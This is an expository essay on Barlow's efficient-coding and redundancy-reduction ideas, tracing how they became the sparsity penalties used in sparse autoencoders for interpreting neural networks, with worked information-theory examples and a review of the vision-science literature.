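# Barlow's efficient coding as a training objective: do sparsity penalties find the features that networks learn?

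## The question and the ideas it rests on

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems recode what reaches the sense organs so that their signals repeat one another less. The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed it for the retina in 1959. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) recounts that he extended it in 1961 to sensory relays throughout the nervous system. Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Their training includes a restriction to keep down the number of units active at once, which derives from Barlow's idea by way of models of vision. Whether Barlow's idea also justifies the restriction in this setting is an open question. An objective that favours economical codes might recover the features a network has learned, or it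 might produce economical features that the network never used.

### Codes, entropy and mutual information

A neural code is a rule that relates events in the world, or activity at an earlier stage of the nervous system, to patterns of activity in a set of nerve cells. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) gives the example of ten nerve fibres observed for a tenth of a second, with the time divided into short intervals in which each fibre either carries an impulse or does not. The resulting pattern is a message, and the code is the table that lists the output message for every input message. A physiologist can also define the message by counting the impulses in a window and ignoring their order (a rate code), or by treating their exact timing as significant (a spike-timing code). Timme and Lapish (2018) explain in *A Tutorial for Information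 Theory in Neuroscience* that the same mathematics handles both.

That mathematics starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone has looked at it. If a variable X takes the state x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

summed over all the states. The unit is the bit, and one can think of the number of bits as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to pin the state down. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent fair coins have 2 bits between them. Lopsided probabilities lower the figure. A neuron that fires in half of all intervals has 1 bit of entropy per interval, like the coin. A neuron that fires in a tenth of them has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "silent" is usually right.

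Dependence lowers the joint entropy too. Timme and Lapish imagine two coins that are each fair when tossed alone but tend to agree: both heads 40 per cent of the time, both tails 40 per cent, and each of the two mismatches 10 per cent. Their joint entropy is about 1.72 bits (the tutorial prints 1.73), although the separate entropies still add up to 2. The missing 0.28 bits are the mutual information between the coins,

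I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

which is the amount by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is a stimulus and Y a neuron's response, mutual information measures how much the response reveals about the stimulus. If X and Y are both neurons, it measures how far they duplicate each other. The same subtraction for any number of units, the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, gives the total correlation, which is zero when the units are independent. Barlow's own term, redundancy, is a related but different quantity: the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused.

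### Activation vectors, features and superposition

Most artificial networks represent an input with numbers rather than nerve impulses. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, called the layer's activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers often study the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. There is one such total for each token (a word or a piece of one). A vector of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, so questions about what a network represents are partly questions about geometry.

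The obvious first step is to ask what each single unit responds to. It often works badly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal workings, describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and many have turned from single neurons to directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the units of a layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum of such patterns,

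h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where φ₁ is the direction of the first feature, α₁ is the strength of that feature on the present input, and so on.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give an example from a vision network. Its activation vectors for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball added up to nearly its vector for an image of an elephant with a pink ball. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two animals together gave the same result. Over ten such cases, the effect was statistically clear in the activation vectors and absent from the raw pixels. There are also counterexamples, including features that take more than one dimension to represent, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

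Strictly speaking, a learned feature is a variable that a trained network represents and uses in its later computation. The definition requires use because an observer may be able to decode a variable from the activations even though no later computation depends on it.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by using directions that are not orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which fits two features into a single number. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, which happens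 with probability p², because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present.

How well the scheme works depends on the decoder, the procedure that reads the features back. One decoder applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to h and to −h separately. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 per cent when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active together and the decoder is nonlinear.

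Small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that share dimensions in this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates that a reading along one of them is 1.31 instead of 1 when a neighbour is also active. In spaces with many dimensions, far more features fit for a given amount of interference,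 because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each sit on their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron will respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and the space holds no more features than before.

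### Autoencoders and the search for a dictionary

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. An encoder turns the input x into a code z, a decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂, and training reduces the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖². In the classic use, z has far fewer entries than x, so the network has to compress. A sparse autoencoder can have more entries in z than in x, but only a few of them may be nonzero for any one input. The intuition, according to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that a whole dataset spans many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few.

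When the purpose is to interpret another network, x is that network's activation vector. Each unit of z is a latent. The decoder gives each latent a direction and adds that direction to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activity. The full set of directions is the dictionary. For the middle layers of a language model, Barez and colleagues report dictionaries with four to eight times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. Training keeps most latents at zero, either by penalizing activity or by limiting how many can be active at a time, commonly to between 32 and 150. The reconstruction is then a short weighted sum of directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector itself has this form, which raises the hope that latents and features might match one to one.

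A dictionary appeals to researchers because it lists concepts nobody thought to ask about. Published examples include latents for the Byzantine Empire, the symptoms of meningitis, and two-digit numbers between 10 and 20. To find out whether a model represents a concept named in advance, such as dogs, a researcher can train a simple classifier on the model's activations for texts with and without dogs. Peng and colleagues concede that sparse autoencoders have mostly done worse than such simple methods on these concepts. Safety is another motive, because tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot establish that it lacks one, and they may miss an intention that the model's outputs conceal. Barez and colleagues count both among the problems for which researchers most need to look inside the model. A dictionary would help, provided that its entries are variables the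 network uses and not by-products of how researchers built the dictionary.

### The argument and the counterargument

One line of reasoning from Barlow to the sparse dictionary has four premises:

1. Good codes reduce redundancy.
2. Penalising activity reduces redundancy.
3. The least redundant code gives each real factor its own unit.
4. Trained networks represent those factors.

Therefore a sparse dictionary, trained on a network's activations, recovers what the network learned.

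The first premise is Barlow's hypothesis, originally a claim about sensory relays, treated as a standard for codes in general. A code that meets this standard conveys nearly the same information through a channel of smaller capacity. Sparse codes can also be justified without this premise. *Binary Sparse Codes* lists efficient coding as one of several independent arguments for them, along with energy use and the capacity of associative memories.

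Under the second premise, sparsity is the way to reach Barlow's goal of reducing redundancy. A unit that is active a tenth of the time has at most 0.47 bits of entropy per interval, compared with 1 bit for a unit active half the time. A penalty that makes units rarely active therefore lowers the sum of their separate entropies. If the whole code still conveys as much information as before, less of that sum can be duplicated information. Barez and colleagues trace the same path historically, from Barlow and the vision scientist David Field, through sparse models of natural images in the 1990s, to sparse autoencoders.

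The third premise is that the data come from "real factors" that vary independently. A real factor is a variable that helps to generate the data, such as whether a scene contains an elephant or whether it contains a pink ball. If the factors are independent, a code with one unit for each is factorial, meaning that its units are statistically independent, and it has no redundancy left to remove. Units that mix elephant and ball will generally depend on each other. On this reasoning, a search for the least redundant code should find the factors themselves.

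Klindt and colleagues make the fullest case for the fourth premise. In their model, hidden factors z generate the data, x = g(z), and a network turns the data into activations, y = f(x). Both g and f can be highly nonlinear. They draw on identifiability theory, the study of when data determine the hidden variables behind them. The combined map from z to y is linear if it is invertible and every factor matters to the task on which the network was trained. The activation vector is then a linear mixture of the factors, in superposition if there are more factors than dimensions. To recover the factors, they use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a vector with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries. Under its conditions, sparse coding returns the original factors, though possibly in a different order. This argument hardly relies on redundancy, but it does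 require the factors to be sparse.

The counterargument starts from a finding about the brain. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found that as monkeys learned to discriminate visual patterns, the neurons under study overlapped more in the information they carried about the task. If good codes reduce redundancy, one would expect learning to reduce this overlap. On this argument, learning spreads task information over many units, while a sparsity objective favours codes in which units do not repeat one another, so the objective must fail wherever a network has learned a task by sharing information among its units. Extending the finding from monkeys to autoencoders assumes both that the overlap between neurons, or task redundancy, is the kind of redundancy that a sparsity penalty lowers, and that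 artificial networks acquire such overlap in training, as the monkeys' cortex did.

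## Barlow's redundancy hypothesis and his revision of it

Barlow proposed in a 1961 paper that good codes reduce redundancy, but forty years later he no longer accepted the idea in that form. He told Husbands in 2006, in *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, that he had first talked about it in 1955 at a meeting on animal behaviour, whose proceedings took six years to appear. The psychologist Fred Attneave had published a very similar proposal, based on the study of perception, before that talk.

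*Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (Attneave, 1954) describes a guessing game played with a picture of a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall. The picture is divided into 4,000 small cells, and a player goes through them row by row, guessing the colour of each until the guess is right. Guessing at random would produce about 4,000 errors. The six people who played made between 13 and 26, because surfaces keep their colour, edges keep their direction, and one side of the bottle mirrors the other. Attneave estimated that the picture contains at most 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, so at least 97.5 per cent is redundant. He thought it likely that a major function of perception is to "strip away some of the redundancy of stimulation" and describe the world more economically.

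### What sensory relays might be for

Barlow came to the same idea from physiology. In 1961 he asked what sensory relays do. A relay is a place where one set of nerve cells passes messages to another, and Barlow used the word loosely enough to include the highest levels of the brain. He offered three answers, which he did not consider mutually exclusive. The password hypothesis is that a relay detects particular stimuli that call for a particular response. For instance, frogs snap at small moving objects, and some cells in the frog's retina respond most vigorously to them. The controlled pass-characteristic hypothesis is that a relay is an adjustable filter, which other parts of the nervous system set to suit their current needs. Both hypotheses imply that relays discard much of the incoming information.

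In the redundancy-reducing hypothesis, Barlow's version of efficient coding, the recoding loses comparatively little information. Barlow pointed out that a morning paper does not report that the sun set the night before, and nobody concludes that it failed to set. Readers know what usually happens and can fill the gap. In the ideal case, the code is reversible, meaning that each input message has its own output message, so one could recover the input from the output without error.

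To quantify this, Barlow assumed a noiseless channel in which each fibre either carries an impulse or does not in each short interval. Three quantities limit what the channel can carry: the number of fibres F, the number of intervals per second R, and the average number of impulses per second in each fibre, I. He called these assumptions oversimple and unproved. There was already some evidence that nerve messages depend on the total number of impulses over a longer period, which would make a fibre's real capacity much smaller. But he thought it safer to overestimate the nervous system's efficiency than to underestimate it, because any particular inefficiency would be easy to add later.

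Under these assumptions the capacity in bits per second is

C = −FR [ (I/R) log₂(I/R) + (1 − I/R) log₂(1 − I/R) ].

The ratio I/R is the proportion of intervals in which a fibre carries an impulse. The bracket, with its minus sign, is therefore the entropy of one fibre in one interval, and multiplying by F and R gives the figure for the whole channel over a second. If messages carry H bits on average and last T seconds, then

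redundancy = 1 − H/(CT).

A relay that must keep its information can lower this fraction only by lowering C. Barlow treated the number of fibres and the number of intervals as fixed, so C depends only on the average rate of impulses. Capacity is greatest when a fibre fires in half of all intervals. Nerve fibres normally fire less often than that, so lowering the rate lowers capacity. The hypothesis then becomes a rule that Barlow called economy of impulses, under which a relay should use the reversible code that needs the fewest impulses on average. Common inputs get outputs with few impulses or none. A rare input may need more impulses after recoding than before, but this adds little to the average because the input is rare.

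### Two fibres in, two fibres out

Barlow illustrated the rule with a relay that has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. In any interval there are four possible inputs (neither fibre fires, A alone, B alone, or both) and four possible outputs. There are 24 ways to assign each input its own output, all reversible. He supposed that A and B both fire fairly infrequently and that B almost never fires without A. He gave no probabilities, but the following ones fit his description.

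| Input | Probability | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | Neither |
| A alone | 0.20 | X alone |
| A and B together | 0.05 | Y alone |
| B alone | almost 0 | X and Y together |

The most common input gets the output with no impulses, and the rarest gets the output with two. Only two of the 24 codes do this, and they are identical except that the output fibres are swapped. In the code shown, Y fires whenever B does, and X fires when A and B differ, which is usually when A fires without B.

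Before recoding, A fires in 25 per cent of intervals and B in 5 per cent, for an average of 0.30 impulses per message. Afterwards, X fires in 20 per cent and Y in 5 per cent, for an average of 0.25. The joint entropy stays at 0.992 bits because the recoding loses no information. The separate entropies add up to 1.098 bits for A and B, and 1.008 for X and Y, so total correlation falls from about 0.106 to 0.017 bits. Some correlation remains because X and Y almost never fire together, whereas independent fibres with these rates would do so in 1 per cent of intervals.

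Barlow's own measure of redundancy also falls, from about 19 per cent to 9 per cent, but only because it counts the average firing rate as a limit on capacity. If we instead count a full bit of capacity per interval for every fibre, however rarely it fires, the capacity is 2 bits before and after recoding, and the redundancy stays at 50 per cent.

Neither output stands for A. A physiologist who recorded from X would find a cell that responds to A except when B is present. Barlow predicted that a relay's outputs might correspond to rather complex features of its inputs, and he remarked that nobody could describe X in terms of either input alone. But if A is a real factor in the world, the most economical code has divided it between two units. Researchers on sparse autoencoders call this pattern absorption.

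### More fibres, and the printed newspaper

The search for the best code soon becomes impossible as the number of fibres grows. Three binary fibres allow 40,320 reversible codes, and ten allow a number with 2,640 digits. Barlow supposed that heredity, chance and the difficulty of building certain codes narrow the choice, and that relays remove redundancy in stages. One relay removes the redundancy within small groups of neighbouring fibres, and the next looks for more complex redundancy in what is left. He saw working in stages as an advantage over pattern recognition, where it is much less clear how an early step helps reach the final answer.

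Barlow also knew that the sensory areas of the cortex contain far more cells than the nerves that supply them have fibres. In 1961 this seemed helpful, because spreading the same information over more fibres reduces the total number of impulses. A single fibre that carries 1 bit per interval has to fire half the time, an average of 0.5 impulses per interval. Ten fibres that carry a tenth of a bit each need to fire in only 1.3 per cent of intervals, for a combined average of 0.13 impulses. Barlow speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level a single active cell might represent everything an animal perceives at that instant. A skilled writer can evoke a complicated scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, or at most 53 bits per second. If one cell out of a million fired every tenth of a second, the rate could be almost 200 bits per second, and each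 cell would fire only about once a day.

Even in this paper, redundancy does not keep falling at every stage. The nervous system eventually has to send its representation of the scene to every part that needs it. In Barlow's words, "having edited its newspaper, it must print it and distribute it", and he described the distribution as a process that increases redundancy. A recording in which many cells carry the same message therefore does not refute the 1961 hypothesis, because the cells may belong to a stage after redundancy has been reduced. This makes the hypothesis harder to test. Barlow thought it unlikely that messages spread widely before relays have organised them, but he had no rule for where the reduction ends.

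### Independent units

Barlow wanted a recoder for economy, but he also thought it would help an animal learn. A rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the cue to the correct turning among patterns of stimulation that also occur roughly once a day. If rarer messages contain more impulses, the number of impulses gives the rat some idea of which patterns to consider.

By the late 1980s this second aim had become the more prominent one. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts from the observation that an animal can't tell whether an event predicts a reward unless it knows how often the event happens anyway. The animal cannot keep a tally for every combination of its sensory signals, since even twenty binary units have more than a million joint states. But if the units are independent, the frequency of any logical combination can be calculated from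 just twenty frequencies, one for each unit. If X is active with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.1, for example, then both are active with probability 0.02, X without Y with probability 0.18, and at least one with probability 0.28.

The advantage of a factorial code is that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* credits the idea of such a code to Barlow and colleagues.

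Minimum entropy coding is a way to look for a factorial code by minimizing the sum of the units' separate entropies. All reversible codes for a given set of inputs have the same joint entropy, so the one with the smallest sum also has the smallest total correlation. If its total correlation is zero, the code is factorial.

Barlow and colleagues showed how to find such a code when the probabilities of the inputs form a geometric progression, each a fixed fraction of the one before. For example, suppose four inputs have probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and are numbered in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The right-hand unit is then active with probability 1/3 and the left-hand unit with probability 1/5. The product of these is 1/15, which is the probability of 11. The products for the other three inputs also match their probabilities, so this simple numbering makes the units independent.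 The frequencies of keyboard characters in ordinary text are close to such a progression. For those characters, Barlow and colleagues also approximated a minimum entropy code by repeatedly recoding the bits of a 7-bit code in pairs, triples and so on, much like the relays working in stages that Barlow had imagined in his 1961 paper.

They also proved that a larger output channel can sometimes lower the entropy. For example, suppose one input occurs 97 per cent of the time and three others occur 1 per cent each. Two fibres can distinguish the four inputs if two of the rare inputs activate one fibre each and the third activates both. Each fibre then fires in 2 per cent of intervals, and the total correlation is 0.041 bits. With three fibres, each rare input can activate its own fibre, and the total correlation drops below 0.001 bits. The average number of impulses per interval also falls, from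 0.04 to 0.03.

Economy and independence are different goals, although that example makes them look like one. With two independent inputs, each active half the time, a code with one fibre for each input uses an average of 1 impulse per message, and the fibres are independent. Adding a third fibre that fires alone when both inputs are present lowers the average to 0.75 impulses, so the larger code is more economical. But at most one of the three fibres can now be active at a time, which raises the total correlation from zero to 0.43 bits. The larger code also replaces the two real factors with three combinations of them.

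Barlow's view of redundancy was changing in the same period. In the 1961 paper, he treated it mainly as something for relays to remove, although he already argued that a code fitted to past frequencies acts as a model of the environment. In *Unsupervised Learning*, Barlow (1989) emphasized the model. He argued that the brain uses the redundancy of sensory messages to learn what usually happens, and can then automatically compare incoming messages with this model and immediately notice anything unexpected.

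### What Barlow took back

In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) gave up the claim that redundancy decreases from the sense organs inwards. He wrote that his opinion had changed more on this point than on any other, partly because of criticism and partly because of new facts.

The two human optic nerves together contain just over 2 million fibres. The primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, probably has about a billion neurons, or about 500 per fibre. V1 cannot hold more information about what the eyes have seen than the optic nerves deliver, so if its capacity is greater than theirs, a larger share of it must go unused. Barlow concluded from this anatomy that "redundancy must increase, not decrease".

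Barlow had resisted this conclusion for years by relying on the 1961 formula. If the average firing rate limits capacity, a billion cells that rarely fire need not have more capacity than 2 million fibres that fire often. Assuming intervals of a hundredth of a second and optic nerve fibres that fire ten times a second, V1 would match the capacity of the two optic nerves if each of its cells fired about once every two and three-quarter minutes. Recordings from awake monkeys made such low rates hard to believe, especially recordings from the middle temporal area, a region of visual cortex where cells sustain high firing rates. Husbands quotes Barlow as saying, "I probably hung on to the idea for too long". In 2001 Barlow still thought it just possible that the cortex holds a large reserve of cells that hardly ever fire, but he knew of no convincing evidence for one.

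Even in the retina, where most mammals have vastly more photoreceptors than optic nerve fibres, Barlow found the idea of compression attractive but unproved. Photoreceptors are much slower than nerve fibres, and except in dim light only a small proportion of them are within their working range at any moment, so the reduction in capacity may be smaller than the reduction in cell numbers.

Barlow also argued that in many cases the early visual system only separates the slow and coarse variations in an image from the rest, and carries them perfectly well on other fibres. He therefore rejected the common account that adaptation and lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress one another, discard these variations as redundant. The separation is useful in itself, because a cell that detects fine detail receives less interference and another cell can add up the coarse signal over a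 wide area.

### Why a compressed code is hard to count with

Barlow also changed his mind because a fully compressed code is bad for finding out how often anything happens, which would be true even if the cortex had fewer cells. Such a code can distinguish R different inputs with only log₂ R units, or 20 units for a million inputs, but every unit is active about half the time and each input activates a large group of units.

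It is hard to count how often an input occurs when every unit also responds to other inputs. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and the one of interest occurs ten times. A unit that is active for this message and for half of the others will fire about 505 times. An animal that knew the average could subtract 495 and be left with 10. But the number of other messages that activate the unit varies by about 16 in either direction from one run of 1,000 to the next, which is more than the count of ten being estimated. Pooling several units reduces this error but does not remove it, whereas a unit active only for that message would fire exactly ten times.

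Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001), in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, calculated how much the interference reduces counting efficiency. They measured efficiency as the smallest possible variance of a frequency estimate divided by its actual variance, so an animal at 50 per cent efficiency needs about twice as much experience to learn equally reliably. In their simpler model, which stores counts by changing the sending side of each connection, the number of events that an animal can count at 50 per cent efficiency is smaller than the number of cells. The other model uses Hebbian connections, which change according to the joint activity of the cells at both ends, and its limit is between 0.1 and 0.25 times the number of connections. Both limits are far below the number of events that the same cells could represent unambiguously. Barlow concluded from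 the simpler model that counting R inputs reliably takes about R units instead of log₂ R.

This result concerns learning frequencies and is not a general objection to distributed codes. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow point out that such codes can detect and count many unforeseen events, for which no dedicated unit could be ready. They also found that counting rare but important events efficiently requires more active cells for those events than for common ones. This agrees in one respect with the 1961 rule, which also gives rare inputs more impulses, to save impulses overall.

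Counting is easier when two inputs overlap less, meaning that fewer units are active for both. Barlow wanted to minimise overlap only between inputs that the brain needs to tell apart. Shared units help when an action learned for one input should carry over to another.

Reducing overlap can conflict with reducing redundancy. The three-fibre code for two independent inputs has no overlap, because no fibre is active for more than one combination of inputs. It is better for counting than the code with one fibre per input, but 0.43 bits worse when judged by independence. Barlow noticed more generally that negative correlations between units reduce overlap but add to redundancy, because they are a kind of statistical structure. He therefore doubted that Shannon's measure was the right one for the brain, and suggested that overlap might be the better thing to reduce.

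### Hidden and manifest redundancy

If the brain does not compress its messages, it may still use their redundancy. Barlow now proposed that coding should make redundancy easy to see. Manifest redundancy comes from unequal frequencies of single units and can be found by watching one unit at a time. Hidden redundancy comes from the way units combine and may be very hard to find.

For n binary units, each able to carry 1 bit, the split is exact. Write Hᵢ for the entropy of unit i and H for the joint entropy. Then

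n − H = Σ(1 − Hᵢ) + (ΣHᵢ − H).

The left side is the unused capacity in bits. The first sum on the right is the manifest part, and the bracket after it, the total correlation, is the hidden part.

In the two-fibre relay, the unused capacity is 1.01 bits both before and after recoding. At the input, 0.90 bits are manifest and 0.11 hidden; at the output, 0.99 are manifest and 0.02 hidden. The recoder has therefore converted hidden redundancy into manifest redundancy without reducing the total. Barlow had first proposed economy of impulses as a form of redundancy reduction, but he later thought it better to regard it as this kind of conversion, which puts redundancy into a standard form that is recognisable wherever a neuron's activity is detectable. If the conversion were complete, the units would be independent and the code factorial.

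The conversion is meant to prevent errors of judgement. An animal that assumed A and B to be independent would expect them to occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125. The true figure is 0.05, so it would be wrong by a factor of four about an event that might matter a great deal. If it assumed the recoded fibres X and Y to be independent, it would expect them to coincide with probability 0.01, when in fact they almost never do, which is a smaller error. Barlow tied the argument to Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. Every term in the rule is a probability, so a brain that reasons this way needs a code from which it can easily read frequencies and dependences.

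Barlow conceded that a factorial code for the enormous number of sensory signals would be extremely hard to achieve, and that the brain could do it only hierarchically. The need for many steps might explain why the cortex has so many cells. He added that redundancy depends on what the animal already knows. A feature of the environment is informative until the animal can predict it, and then becomes redundant. Shannon's definition assumes that the statistics are fully known and never change, which is rarely true for an animal that is still learning.

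Sparse coding survived the revision better than compression did. Barlow wrote that economizing on the number of neurons is a bad idea, but economizing on the number of active neurons is a good one. A unit that fires once in a thousand intervals conveys about 10 bits when it fires, enough to matter in a decision. He compared the brain when it has to choose to an animal in a hurry at a fork in the road, which needs a simple sign to food or safety and has no time for the detailed evidence behind it. In 1972 he had suggested that perception rests on a fairly small number of active "cardinal cells", each more selective than a unit in a typical distributed code but less selective than a cell reserved for a single complete percept. In 2001 he was reluctant to abandon this idea, provided that the sparse code had little overlap and kept most of the information. He also accepted the separate argument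 that sparse coding saves energy, since impulses in the cortex use a lot of it.

### What is left of the first premise

Barlow's revision therefore qualifies the principle that good codes reduce redundancy. The principle holds where the task is to send messages through a narrow channel, as may be the case in the optic nerve. But Barlow came to think that full compression would harm a system that has to learn from its messages. He concluded that he had been wrong in his early work, as had Attneave, to assume that a code could be judged without considering its purpose.

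His retraction is also limited, because the comparison between optic nerve and cortex concerns unused capacity and leaves open whether cortical neurons duplicate one another. In the example with one common input and three rare ones, when the code grows from two fibres to three, the unused share of capacity, at one bit per fibre, rises from 88 to 92 per cent, while total correlation nearly disappears. Redundancy in Barlow's sense could likewise increase between the eye and the cortex as neurons become more numerous and more independent. The neurons could also become less independent, and counting them cannot show which happens.

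Premise 1 can be repaired by replacing redundancy with hidden redundancy. The repaired premise is that good codes leave few dependences between their units for a later stage to discover. Sparse dictionaries need this version because, like V1, they expand the code, usually having several times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. They therefore can't be defended as compression in the 1961 sense. But the repair creates a problem, because total correlation, overlap and the number of impulses all had a claim to be the quantity that a good code minimises, and Barlow's own examples and arguments show that minimising one need not minimise the others. A penalty on activity acts directly only on the number of impulses.

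Barlow's revised premise is about which code would best serve an animal that must estimate probabilities, form associations and choose what to do, not about what a network has learned.

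## How redundancy reduction became a sparsity penalty

Barlow's idea became a penalty on activity in 1990s models of how the visual cortex represents natural scenes. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted two ways for a visual system to exploit the redundancy of images. A compact code describes images with fewer units while minimizing squared error. A sparse distributed code keeps the same number of units, and all of them respond equally often across all images, but only a few respond to any one image. Field did not claim that such a code removes the input's redundancy, which reappears in the cells' firing pattern, much as Barlow later described hidden redundancy becoming manifest.

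Field measured sparsity by kurtosis, a statistic based on the fourth power of a unit's response. Kurtosis is high when a unit stays near zero on most images and responds strongly to a few. For 55 natural scenes, it peaked when the code's filters had the same bandwidths as cells in the mammalian visual cortex. A cell's bandwidth is the range of coarse and fine detail it responds to. Field concluded that the visual system is close to optimal for natural scenes if "optimal" means sparse rather than compact.

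### Learning a dictionary for images

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, let an algorithm learn the filters. They treated a patch of an image as a weighted sum,

I(x,y) = Σ aᵢφᵢ(x,y),

where each basis function φᵢ is a small pattern of light and dark, and the coefficient aᵢ is the strength of that pattern in the patch. A sparse autoencoder uses the same kind of sum, with an activation vector in place of the patch.

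Olshausen and Field started from Barlow's minimum entropy coding, which makes units less dependent by lowering their individual entropies. There are many ways to lower an entropy, and they chose sparsity because of a belief about natural images, not because of information theory. They conjectured that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any natural image, so they looked for coefficients whose distributions peak at zero.

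The algorithm minimises

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which λ sets the weight and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) as the function S, with similar results. All three give a larger penalty when activity is spread over several coefficients than when the same activity is concentrated in one. With |x|, for example, the penalty is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71), a vector of the same length.

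For each patch, the algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise E with the basis functions fixed. It then adjusts the basis functions slightly to lower the average E over many patches. On three artificial datasets made from known sparse components, it recovered the components, even when they were not orthogonal.

The natural images were ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, which Olshausen and Field cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They used 192 basis functions. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of these had become small edge-like patterns, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Simple cells in V1 respond to patterns of this kind, and the match was good but not exact. The functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells.

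Training also lowered the entropy of a typical coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, at a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance. Over 192 coefficients, the sum of the separate entropies fell by roughly 115 bits per patch. If the joint entropy stayed the same, total correlation fell by the same amount. But Olshausen and Field did not report the joint entropy, so their figures are consistent with a large reduction in dependence but do not establish that it occurred.

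Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then studied codes with more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. Many combinations of coefficients can then reproduce the same patch, and the penalty selects one that uses few functions. A unit's response therefore depends on which other functions could account for the patch, so it is no longer a weighted sum of the pixels. They proposed that this explains the weak nonlinearities physiologists had observed in simple cells. Sparse autoencoders usually have overcomplete dictionaries too.

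### How much redundancy the edge-like filters remove

Before 1996, the usual way to reduce redundancy in images was to remove correlations. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and the coefficients along these directions are uncorrelated. For natural images, these directions are broad patterns that look nothing like the patterns that cortical cells respond to most strongly. Olshausen and Field pointed out that images with the same amplitude spectrum but scrambled phases, which are essentially textured noise, give components that look identical to those of natural images. Principal components therefore do not reflect the edges in natural images.

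Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) explain the difference geometrically in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*. Whitening rotates the data to their principal axes and rescales each axis to a variance of 1. If the data are Gaussian, the new coordinates are independent. If the data are a linear mixture of non-Gaussian sources, recovering the sources takes one more rotation. Correlations can't identify that rotation, because whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) estimates it from higher-order statistics such as kurtosis. On natural images, ICA also produces edge-like filters, and Simoncelli and Olshausen count sparse coding as a form of ICA.

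They also call the name ICA a bit of a misnomer, because the method is guaranteed to find independent components only if the data are a linear mixture of suitable sources. Images are not, because objects hide one another instead of adding up. The responses of two edge filters are nearly uncorrelated, but when one response is large, the other varies more widely. Removing this dependence requires a nonlinear step, such as dividing each response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses. Models of cortical neurons already included this kind of division for other reasons.

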